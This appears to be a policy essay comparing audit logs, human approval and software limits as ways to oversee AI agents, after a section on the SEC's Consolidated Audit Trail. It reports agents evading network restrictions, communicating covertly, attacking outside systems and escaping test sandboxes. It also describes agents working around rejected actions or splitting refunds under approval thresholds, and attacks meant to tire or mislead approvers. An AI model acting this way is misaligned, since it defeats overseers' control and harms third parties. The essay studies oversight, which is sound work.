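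Building the CAT took much longer than the joint investigation. The SEC proposed the rule in 2010, adopted it in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA declared the system fully implemented in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. Aviation's 25-hour recorder rule took less time, at eight and a half years.

### More data and higher costs than planned

Under the 2016 plan, the Consolidated Audit Trail was expected to take in more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, it actually took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total averages about 611 billion per trading day. Someone reading one record a second would need more than 19,000 years to read one day's data, so people see only the records that software selects.

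Options account for much of the growth in market data. A single stock can have hundreds of options, and market makers may reprice all of them whenever the share price moves. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion options quotes per day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The cost of running the CAT also rose. In 2016, the SEC estimated it at about $55.8 million a year. The first version of the 2025 budget came to more than $248 million. After a series of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate. At 2024's volume, that is roughly one dollar per million events, so the log is expensive only because it has so many entries. The budget leaves out what brokers spend on preparing their own reports.

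Some of the savings come from keeping records for less time. RegAlert reports that the changes of March 2026 also let the operators delete CAT data more than three years old and cap their spending. The SEC expects the package to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Three years is enough for routine surveillance, but prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. In a similar case involving shares, the original CAT records would be gone unless an investigator had copied them in time.

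### The 2026 dispute

In April 2026, the SEC opened a review of the whole system and asked, among many other questions, whether it should replace the CAT. Respondents showed broad support for changing who runs the CAT and who pays for it.

FINRA has argued for keeping a comprehensive audit trail. It uses data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to look for spoofing, insider trading and brokers who trade ahead of their own customers, and to check whether customers got the best available price. The data also help it decide which firms to examine, and FINRA says it now has to ask those firms for less information. Trading in a single share can span many of the 29 exchanges, roughly 40 private trading systems and hundreds of brokers that fill orders themselves, so no single market has a complete record. FINRA says that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud and manipulation.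 That is plausible, but a count of cases that regulators could not have brought without the CAT would be better evidence. FINRA has a stake in the outcome, since its subsidiary operates the database and it wants the loans that financed the CAT's construction to be repaid as part of any transition.

FINRA was among the critics of how the CAT is governed. A committee of the exchanges and FINRA runs the system, and each of its 28 members had one vote at the time of FINRA's letter. Major decisions need 19 votes. Four corporate groups, each owning several exchanges, together held 21 votes, and as few as two of the groups could block a decision. FINRA had only one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of share trading that takes place away from exchanges. It argued that the SEC should also have to find the money for the system, because the SEC decides much of what the system must do.

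Brokers had objected to the CAT's costs for years. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, blamed insular decision-making for large cost overruns. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC order that set up one funding arrangement, and opponents challenged the funding model again in March 2026. The CAT still had no permanent funding model eleven years after the exchanges and FINRA first proposed a way to pay for it.

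Lower costs or fairer voting would not answer the privacy objection. The original plan would have put the names, birth dates and social security numbers of ordinary investors into one database, linked to everything they traded. The American Securities Association, another industry group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The association feared both hackers working for foreign states and government surveillance without a warrant. In a February 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) also raised concerns about personal information and weak cybersecurity.

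The critics largely won on this point. In 2020, the SEC exempted the system from collecting social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the deletion of personal data already collected.

Regulators can still use the customer code to follow one customer across brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This seems a reasonable compromise, because software needs the code to find a pattern, and a name is useful only once an analyst has a suspicion to pursue. The extra request does add to the delay in each investigation.

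In August, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced instructions to staff that included drafting a rule to replace the one from 2012, as quoted in Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*. The Commission proposed the new rule on November 20, 2026. It would end the exchanges' joint responsibility for the CAT and have the SEC own and run the system with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, either directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chooses.

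Most of the large organizations involved had already asked for something similar. Legis1 lists SIFMA, FINRA, the trading firm Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX as supporters of funding by Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe also wanted all exchanges to have equal access to the data. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, although it would give control of the whole database to the government, whose surveillance the group had warned about. The removal of names probably made that easier to accept.

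If the SEC adopts the rule, security and funding will remain risks. The agency has had trouble protecting its own files. In July 2026, its inspector general was investigating a leak of case files, which the American Securities Association cited as proof that holding personal data is dangerous (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). FINRA expects funding through the federal budget to be more stable than the present arrangement, but Congress could cut it, which might slow processing or shorten the time data is stored. The SEC is taking comments until January 25, 2027, and has set no date for a final rule.

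## The case for letting AI systems act and reviewing the record

Supporters of after-the-fact review want AI agents to act without waiting for a person, as long as every action leaves a record. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) calls control over every decision an agent makes "the enemy of efficiency" and argues that people should instead have a complete record of what agents do on their computers, in a form that exposes tampering. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

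Neither Zhang nor Anthropic would rely on a log alone. Zhang's software can hold a risky action until a person approves it, and Anthropic wants people to be able to watch and interrupt. Nian and colleagues, who hold that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", also want software to check actions before they run. They argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace, in response to those who think blocking matters more than auditing.

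### Flight recorders for AI agents

The idea of logging agents' actions predates most of the agents now in use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), written when agents still sometimes failed at simple tasks, proposed three measures: identifiers that show which agent is behind a request, live monitoring, and activity logs. Both the company running an agent and the companies whose tools it uses could keep logs. For the online shop, the shop's log would show how the agent arrived at a refund, and the payment provider's log would show what happened to the money. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, partly because such logs could expose a great deal about the people who use agents.

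More recent proposals explicitly borrow the idea of aviation's black box. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder for AI agents" that saves each run in a sealed folder, including the prompts, the tool calls and any work passed to other agents. An investigator can replay the run months later, or compare two runs to see what changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes keeping the record outside any system the agents can alter. It cites an incident at OpenAI in 2026, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The proposed recorder would help investigators reconstruct such an attack, but it would not restrain the agents.

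Recording actions takes little time. Zhang's program logs an action with a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds and can handle about 400 actions a second. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which is an advantage over human workers.

Few rules yet require such records. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), cybersecurity rules for vehicles already require manufacturers to be able to trace their software's actions from end to end, but no equivalent rules cover agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks. The paper predicts that the first requirement across these fields will come only after an incident forces it, much as a near miss at San Francisco led to longer cockpit recordings.

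### More actions than people to approve them

The main argument against approving every action is that there are too many. Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 2,770 hours to approve them all, which is more than a working year.

Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Supporters of reviewing afterwards can argue that approving the other 99.2% beforehand would take enormous effort to prevent mistakes that someone could undo anyway. But the figure also supports requiring approval for irreversible actions, because a person could approve all of them, roughly 8,000, in about 22 hours. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy, so the irreversible share is probably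 higher in some other fields. Claude classified the actions, and it often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

Approval also becomes harder as tasks grow longer. Anthropic estimated that people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

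### From approving to interrupting

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it requires the user's approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People who had used it fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it 750 times.

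Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it stops. The company concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article for security specialists, agrees that this is a deliberate change of strategy, not recklessness. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

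The Decoder has a point, since even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of these interruptions look like ordinary steering rather than attempts to prevent harm. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

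These figures measure how habits change, not whether the new habits are safer. Anthropic did not compare the damage done in sessions with and without automatic approval, so its claim about safety benefits remains a judgement. It also has a commercial interest because it sells the agent. The findings may not apply to other fields, where people often can't test an agent's work before releasing it, as programmers can. Most importantly, users who watch and interrupt an agent are monitoring it live. Their behaviour supports the case against compulsory approval, but it is weak evidence for letting an agent run all night and reading the log in the morning.

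Developers also argue that frequent requests for permission defeat their own purpose. In *Auto-review*, an announcement from the coding-tool company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the same problem and a mode meant to address it, in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before work starts. The user still gives approval beforehand, but one decision covers dozens of actions.

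### Mistakes that only a collection of records can show

Some errors can't be seen in any single action. Suppose a company's agent screens 500 men and 500 equally qualified women for similar jobs, and passes 150 of the men but only 120 of the women. A manager approving each rejection would see a plausible reason every time, and the gap would show only when someone counted the results. Chan and colleagues use hiring as an example of this kind of diffuse harm. They add that it may take years to appear, so companies may have to keep an agent's logs long after they have retired it.

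Another of their examples is pricing. One shop's agent raising a price means little, but many agents raising prices together may amount to collusion. As with spoofing on the stock market, the evidence is in the combination of actions.

The OpenAI incident followed this course too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Over those months, agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The audit showed how these events were connected, but too late to prevent the damage.

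Hidden patterns are a reason to keep and analyse logs, but not to drop approval. The hiring company could have a manager approve every rejection and still count the results each month. Of the arguments so far, only the shortage of approvers and their fading attention are reasons against approval itself.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Records can also help companies that had no part in the original mistake. OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests on its own models. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. It could find them only because it had kept the transcripts.

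A lesson from one AI agent's mistake may apply more widely than a lesson from one human worker's. Agents built on the same model can share its weaknesses, as Chan and colleagues note, so one firm's log may reveal a fault that affects every other firm using the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for paying more attention to what happens after harm, because even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably predict problems that emerge only in use.

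However, four incidents among 141,000 transcripts are easy to miss until someone knows what to look for. A company that finds an embarrassing mistake in its own log may also prefer to keep quiet about it. The aviation industry dealt with that reluctance through protected reporting and independent investigators, neither of which a recorder provides.

### Will operators take care if they have to answer for the record?

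The remaining argument is that firms have an incentive to supervise their agents properly if a court or regulator can read the log and make them pay for the agents' mistakes. An obvious objection is that an AI system, unlike a pilot who might lose a licence, does not fear punishment. Supporters can reply that the operator does, and that the operator chooses the model, grants the permissions and decides how many people read the log.

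In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm after it happens with imposing safety requirements beforehand, and worked out when the threat of having to pay is enough. The choice between logs and approval is not exactly the same, because a reviewer may find an error in a log before it hurts anyone. But a firm that reviews its logs only to avoid paying damages responds to the same incentive.

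*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the underlying model. A firm spends *x* on care, and an accident causing harm *h* then happens with probability *p(x)*. If the firm must pay for all the harm, its expected cost is *x + p(x)h*, which is also the total expected cost to society. The level of care that minimises the firm's cost therefore minimises society's cost too.

Suppose a firm's agent has a 5% chance each year of leaking customer files, which would cost the customers $100,000. Spending $2,000 a year on closer log review would cut the chance to 1%.

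| The firm's situation | Expected yearly cost without the review | Expected yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| It has only $40,000 to lose | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Victims sue successfully in 40% of cases | $2,000 | $2,400 |

The first firm pays for the review. The other two save money by skipping it, although reviewing would reduce their customers' losses by an average of $4,000 a year. Shavell's 1984 comparison depends on four conditions, two of which appear in the last two rows.

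Liability, which applies after harm occurs, has the advantage over regulation when a firm understands the risks of its activity better than a regulator does. A firm running AI agents knows which tools, files and customers its agents deal with, so this mostly favours reviewing their actions afterwards. But the firm did not train the model, and the developer often can't see how customers use it. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link customers' separate requests into a single session of work.

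Liability also depends on victims noticing that they have been harmed. A customer who receives the wrong refund will probably complain, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how the agent treated everyone else. The errors that are hardest to detect without a log are therefore among the least likely to lead to a lawsuit. To catch them, an outside auditor or regulator has to search the logs without waiting for a complaint.

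Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this can be true of large firms too, and cites strong evidence of the problem from environmental damage. Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so governments may have to require it. Insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the price accordingly. Audit logs might make that possible, which is one of the better arguments for requiring them.

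A firm can escape a lawsuit if its victims can't identify it as the operator. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance of escape. If victims succeed in 40% of cases, courts should award $250,000 for a harm of $100,000, which brings the expected payment back to $100,000. This works only if the firm has $250,000, so it fails for small firms that are hard to trace.

Identifiers on agents would make tracing easier, but someone has to attach them. Chan and colleagues warn that people can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware, and that a malicious operator might do so to avoid detection. Zhang's recorder is meant for personal computers, but Zhang acknowledges that it offers no protection against someone with full control of the machine.

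Shavell (2012) shows that judging a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred is cheaper and allows a closer examination of each case. Logs suit this approach because a firm can store everything and read closely only the entries that a complaint concerns. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $45 each, they lose $450,000 in total, but no single customer has a good reason to sue. Somebody would have to combine their claims, or a regulator would have to act for them.

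Even an operator who meets all four conditions may run too many agents. Under the negligence rule, an operator pays damages only if it took less care than the courts require. Once it takes enough care, other people bear the remaining risk, and the rule gives it no reason not to double the number of agents.

The threat of punishment also has an upper limit. A company worth $1 billion loses the same amount whether its agents cause $1 billion of harm or $100 billion, so the larger disaster gives it no more reason to be careful. A larger fine would not help, and insurers have limits too. A fine on the company also may not reach the manager who decided to skip the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a named person on record for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. They insist that "the name is decoration" unless the record can lead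 to a correction or penalty.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally best. The 1984 article concluded that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, while regulation should constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Mistakes by a shop's refund agent are ordinary accidents, but an agent that can switch off part of a power grid could seriously endanger health.

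## The case for human approval of each action, and how well approval works

Supporters of approval for each action start with harms that can't be undone. If an AI agent wrongly tries to switch off part of a power grid, a person who has to approve the command can prevent the outage. Someone who reviews the log the next morning may learn what caused the outage and can prevent a repeat, but people will already have gone hours without electricity.

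Refusing an action also tends to cause less trouble than repairing the damage. If the online shop holds back a correct refund, the customer gets it a few hours late, while money paid to a fraudster is gone. Leaving aside the customer's wait, a check is worth making if *p × q × h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of an error, *q* is the share of errors the approver catches, *h* is the harm an error does and *c* is the cost of the check.

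Suppose one refund in 100 is wrong and can't be recovered, and an employee paid $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check each refund, which costs 25 cents. For $400 refunds, errors cost the shop an average of $4 per refund, so checking saves money even if the employee catches only one error in ten. For $20 refunds, errors cost an average of 20 cents, so even a perfect check would cost more than it saves.

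This sum includes only the shop's own losses. Third parties, such as a stranger whose home address an agent emails to a customer, gain nothing from faster replies and never agreed to the risk. The shop's right to risk its own money to save time doesn't extend to risking the stranger's safety. An employee who reads the email before it goes out can at least stop it.

However, the employee's approval is not the stranger's consent. The employee works for the shop and may have a queue to clear. The argument from consent therefore calls for an approver who is independent of the operator, and most proposals for approving agents' actions don't include one.

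### Who wants people to decide

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as people hand over more control to an agent. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, which they call fully autonomous, the agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits that people set in advance. They oppose only the highest level and accept agents that leave people some control.

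A false alarm in 1980 supports keeping people involved. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. Those people had independent evidence to consult, which an approver lacks if they see only the agent's own description of an action.

Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by sorting the claimed benefits and risks of agents under values such as privacy and safety, and judging how each changes with autonomy. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Their position doesn't require approval of every action, because an agent restricted to a fixed set of tools is not fully autonomous.

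Official guidance also calls for approval of only some actions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, quote the framework for agents from IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. It asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. High stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits set by the user should trigger a checkpoint. The report, which had more than 100 contributors, describes approving every action as impossible for people once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

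Some products already vary the level of human involvement in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under this general duty, but the shop's refund agent would not. The Act also has two much stricter rules for identifying people by their faces or other physical features.

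*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. These requirements don't oblige anyone to approve each action. For many systems, live monitoring with a working stop button could be enough.

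*Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a post on a discussion forum hosted by the Commission, interprets the article more broadly. If an agent reads data, exports it and then deletes the original, each step may look harmless, but together they amount to theft. Sirkkavaara concludes that every consequential action needs its own recorded decision to permit it, deny it or send it to a person. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, objected that this could lead to permanent "pre-clearance" of everything an agent does. Sirkkavaara, who develops a tool for making such decisions, replied that banks already score every transaction and show staff only a small fraction.

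Even on Sirkkavaara's reading, software would make most of the decisions. The structure of the article also counts against a general duty of human approval, because lawmakers included such a duty for only one use, remote biometric identification (for example, matching faces on camera footage to a database). Under the fifth paragraph, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

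This is a very strict form of per-action approval, but it has a large exception. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 5 requires permission earlier, before the cameras start matching faces. It bans the police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes. Even then, each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. Passers-by still haven't consented, but someone outside the investigation has weighed their interests. One authorised use may scan thousands of faces, so the authority approves the whole operation rather than each match.

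The ban is also narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only if the system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If the police search stored footage a week later, this particular ban does not apply.

In an emergency, the police may start using the system before it is authorised, provided that they request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. The deadline applies only to the request, so the system may run for more than a day before anyone rules on it. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the police should explain why they couldn't ask earlier, and that no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person should rest solely on the system's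 output. These conditions limit the damage from a wrong guess, but deleting a match doesn't undo a street search it has already caused.

The rule on live face recognition has applied since February 2, 2025, but Article 14 does not apply yet. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published on July 24, 2026, changed the timetable but not Article 14's requirements. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include remote biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Police therefore already need permission to start live face recognition, but the Act won't require two people to confirm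 a match until December 2027.

### How carefully people approve

A company can show on a checklist that its system has an approval step. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such checklists with measuring how well the oversight works in practice, which is more expensive. For AI agents, most of the available measurements come from programming.

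Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, although Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this unsafe in most situations.

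Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by paying 1,053 testers, through a research firm, to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts.

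Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Still, the result is too poor to explain away easily. The testers let through six dangerous commands out of seven, and even if working programmers caught twice as many, they would still miss about five in seven and offer little protection.

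People did considerably better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When an agent asked permission for actions that went beyond its task, participants approved 96 of 238 and refused the rest, about 60%. Case-by-case approval also blocked more overreach than rules participants wrote in advance, by 25 percentage points in the first randomised sample, though only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules. The two experiments used different tasks, so averaging their results would be misleading, but they suggest that the share of errors an approver catches varies greatly with the setting.

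Participants interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper warns software designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the same decision automated, since it may only reflect habit or fatigue.

Some prompts also leave out information that even a careful reader would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had allowed all actions without prompting. In 31, the prompt gave too little information (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, without showing the code in that file.

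Attackers can exploit both weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

The damage may also build up over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of the three had opposed fully autonomous agents the year before, so they want human control to work. They apply an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. An employee who has approved an agent's refunds for a year may have forgotten how to investigate a suspicious one.

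They also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they have not observed one. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Much of their evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is uncertain how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose their skills.

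Their remedies include planting known errors among the requests and giving approvers who miss them a break or more training. An operator can also rotate staff, have them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and choose approvers who gain nothing from saying yes. A shop could cheaply add one fake $450 refund to each day's queue to measure how many errors its own approvers catch.

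### What happens after the decision

Even a careful refusal is useless if the action goes ahead anyway. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether decisions take effect. They hold that a rejected action must not happen, and that an approved action must happen as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold. They looked for failures in three places: the model, which chooses the next tool call; the framework, which is ordinary software around the model that pauses and resumes the work; and the workflow, which connects the person's answer to the action. All tests used copies of data or intercepted the outgoing requests, so the tests affected no real customers.

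Three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, were tested on 100 written situations in a simulated shop's customer service, such as cancelling orders or changing addresses. Each model handled every situation twice, once after an approval and once after a rejection. In the 300 runs with a rejection, no rejected action took place. A model that never did anything would achieve the same result, but these models also completed 293 of the 300 runs with an approval.

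In one of the seven unfinished cases, the customer had agreed to cancel two orders, but the model cancelled the first and then asked again about the second. In another, the model paused to report a price difference on an exchange, which many customers would want to know about. The models also respected refusals in 72 further runs with added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline or an older and broader permission. These are good results, but 100 clean runs per model can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

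The frameworks did worse. CrewAI, which developers use to build agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approvals, but in some task structures it never put the approved step back on its schedule. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, it carried out all 672. It also blocked all 672 rejected actions. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one, in all three tasks and with all three models. Separate replies avoided the problem.

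An agent can cause harm by failing to carry out an approved action, as well as by ignoring a refusal, because the approved action may itself be a safeguard. In a hypothetical example from Deng and colleagues, a military officer approves the cancellation of two strikes, but the agent cancels only one.

The most troubling framework tests involved approvals that had gone out of date. In a simulated bank, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, so the condition no longer held. The Agno framework made the transfer anyway in all four cases with each of the three models, although the researchers had to adapt the set-up for two of the models. In a second test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno made the old transfer before processing the new message,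 again in all four cases per model. To prevent this, a system has to recheck the conditions immediately before it acts and check that nobody has withdrawn the approval.

Deng and colleagues examined publicly shared workflows for n8n, a platform for automating tasks across different apps. They selected 100 with approval steps they could interpret, and in 59 of those they could compare what happened after "Approve" and after "Reject". Rejection stopped the action in 55, but in the other four the action went ahead. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking which answer the person had given. The fourth responded to a rejection by setting the status to "Approved". Checking only that a workflow contained an approval step would have missed all four failures.

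These numbers are not failure rates for agents in general, because the researchers chose situations likely to expose faults and the 672 CrewAI cases repeat 42 proposals under different conditions. The tests do show that the faults exist and can be reproduced. In this study, every failure to respect a rejection came from the ordinary software around the models, which is easier to repair than the models themselves. An operator can look for the same faults by rejecting a test action and checking the affected system to see whether it happened anyway.

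A refusal also blocks only the action the employee was asked to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents, by design, look for another way to finish the task after a denial. If the employee rejects a $450 refund, the agent might offer a $450 voucher instead, and someone has to catch that separately.

### How many approvers it takes

Suppose a company's agents take 50 actions a minute and an approver needs 30 seconds to check each one. Each minute's actions then take 1,500 seconds to check, so the company needs 25 approvers working without a break. Covering the whole day in three eight-hour shifts takes 75 approvers, plus more to cover breaks and days off. If two people had to check every action, as the EU will require for many face matches, the company would need 150 instead of 75.

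Even then the company would fall behind, because actions don't arrive evenly. If 80 come in one minute, 30 have to wait, and approvers who are already fully occupied can catch up only during a quieter minute. The longer an action waits, the more likely its circumstances are to have changed, as they did in the simulated bank.

Three people could keep up with all 50 if they spent three seconds on each action, but that is hardly enough time to do more than click. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare a refund with an order, but not to read a long script.

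Asking people to approve more actions can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, rather than tests on people. In the model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. Suppose, for example, that 500 actions a day include ten dangerous ones. Software picks out 20 actions for approval, including eight of the dangerous ones, and an unhurried approver catches 60% of those eight, or about five. If the same person had to look at all 500 and caught only 14% of the dangerous ones, they would catch one or two. The two percentages are close to the results of the overreach experiment and Anthropic's test.

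### Which actions are consequential?

Supporters of approval can answer the staffing problem by limiting approval to consequential actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, 50 actions a minute would include 24 irreversible ones an hour. One person could check those in 12 minutes, at 30 seconds each.

People who have stopped approving every action often still approve actions in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets an automated check handle approvals for all of Kai's own coding work but approves each action when Claude reviews other teams' code on Kai's behalf. This division follows the argument from consent, since Kai accepts the risk only for Kai's own work. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a company's live services.

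Consequential actions can be hard to recognise before they happen because their effects can depend on facts that aren't in the request. Deleting a folder is trivial if a backup exists but disastrous if the backup failed last week. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. That would help, but the software would have to detect the failed backup.

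Other actions are harmful only in combination, such as reading, exporting and deleting data. An approver who sees only the last step may not realise that it completes a harmful sequence. Approving a whole plan lets people see how the steps fit together, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them. But the agent may then depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, which saved time but meant that they did not examine later changes.

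People and organisations also disagree about what counts as serious. A $450 refund is routine for a furniture shop but alarming for a bookshop. The AI models that Deng and colleagues used to rate the severity of problems agreed only moderately, even with detailed records to judge from. Their agreement scored about 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Someone has to write a rule for which actions need approval, and software has to apply it before any person gets involved. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $200 and the agent splits a $450 refund into three payments of $150, the employee will not be asked to approve any of them.

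## The case for limits fixed in advance and enforced by software

A program that keeps a running total of refunds for each order can stop the shop's agent from splitting a $450 refund into three payments of $150. It would allow the first payment and block the second, which would take the total past the $200 limit. No employee would have to review either payment. Supporters of fixed limits want to control most actions this way. People decide once what an agent may do, software applies that decision to every action within milliseconds, and people read the log later to see which limits were too loose or too tight.

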